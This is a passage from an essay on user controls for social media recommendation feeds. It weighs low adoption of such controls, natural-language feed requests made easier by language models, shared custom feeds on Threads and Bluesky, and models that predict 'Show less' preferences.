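The usual objection to these controls is that few people will use them. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people rarely adopt controls over unwanted content because the controls are hard to use or don't work well. According to figures from the lawsuits against Meta and TikTok, fewer than 2% of minors used many of the optional tools. If 5% of users write an instruction, the other 95% keep the feed they had before, however well the system follows instructions. Trattner accepts this and says better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

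Defenders of these controls can reply that low use partly reflects bad design, and that language models make the controls much easier to use, because writing "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" takes less effort than finding the right menus. Facebook's follow-up questions reach people when they have just reacted to a post, so they don't have to remember that a settings page exists. Popowski and colleagues also found no significant increase in burden or frustration among the people who went through their interview.

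This reply is plausible, but the experiments don't yet strongly support it. People who have joined a study will usually answer an interviewer's questions, and Liu's system took participants to the sliders after every five articles whether or not they had asked. Neither study shows how many people would use the controls unprompted. Making a request easier can also make it worse. A single sentence in a chat box is close to the first descriptions in Popowski's study, which often left out things that people cared about, and the interview improved on them by having people do more work. Frequent questions would also annoy users.

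Sharing could reduce the effort further. On Threads, people can repost someone else's "Dear Algo" request to apply it to their own feed. Popowski and colleagues report that Bluesky users can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. One enthusiast can therefore do the work for many others, though they then rely on that person's judgment about what to leave out.

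Controls may benefit even people who never use them. X's model already predicts whether someone will press "Not interested", and Meta trained a model to predict preferences from its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons. A platform could give these predictions more weight in everyone's default feed. As with surveys, though, the predictions would be least reliable for people unlike those who use the controls.
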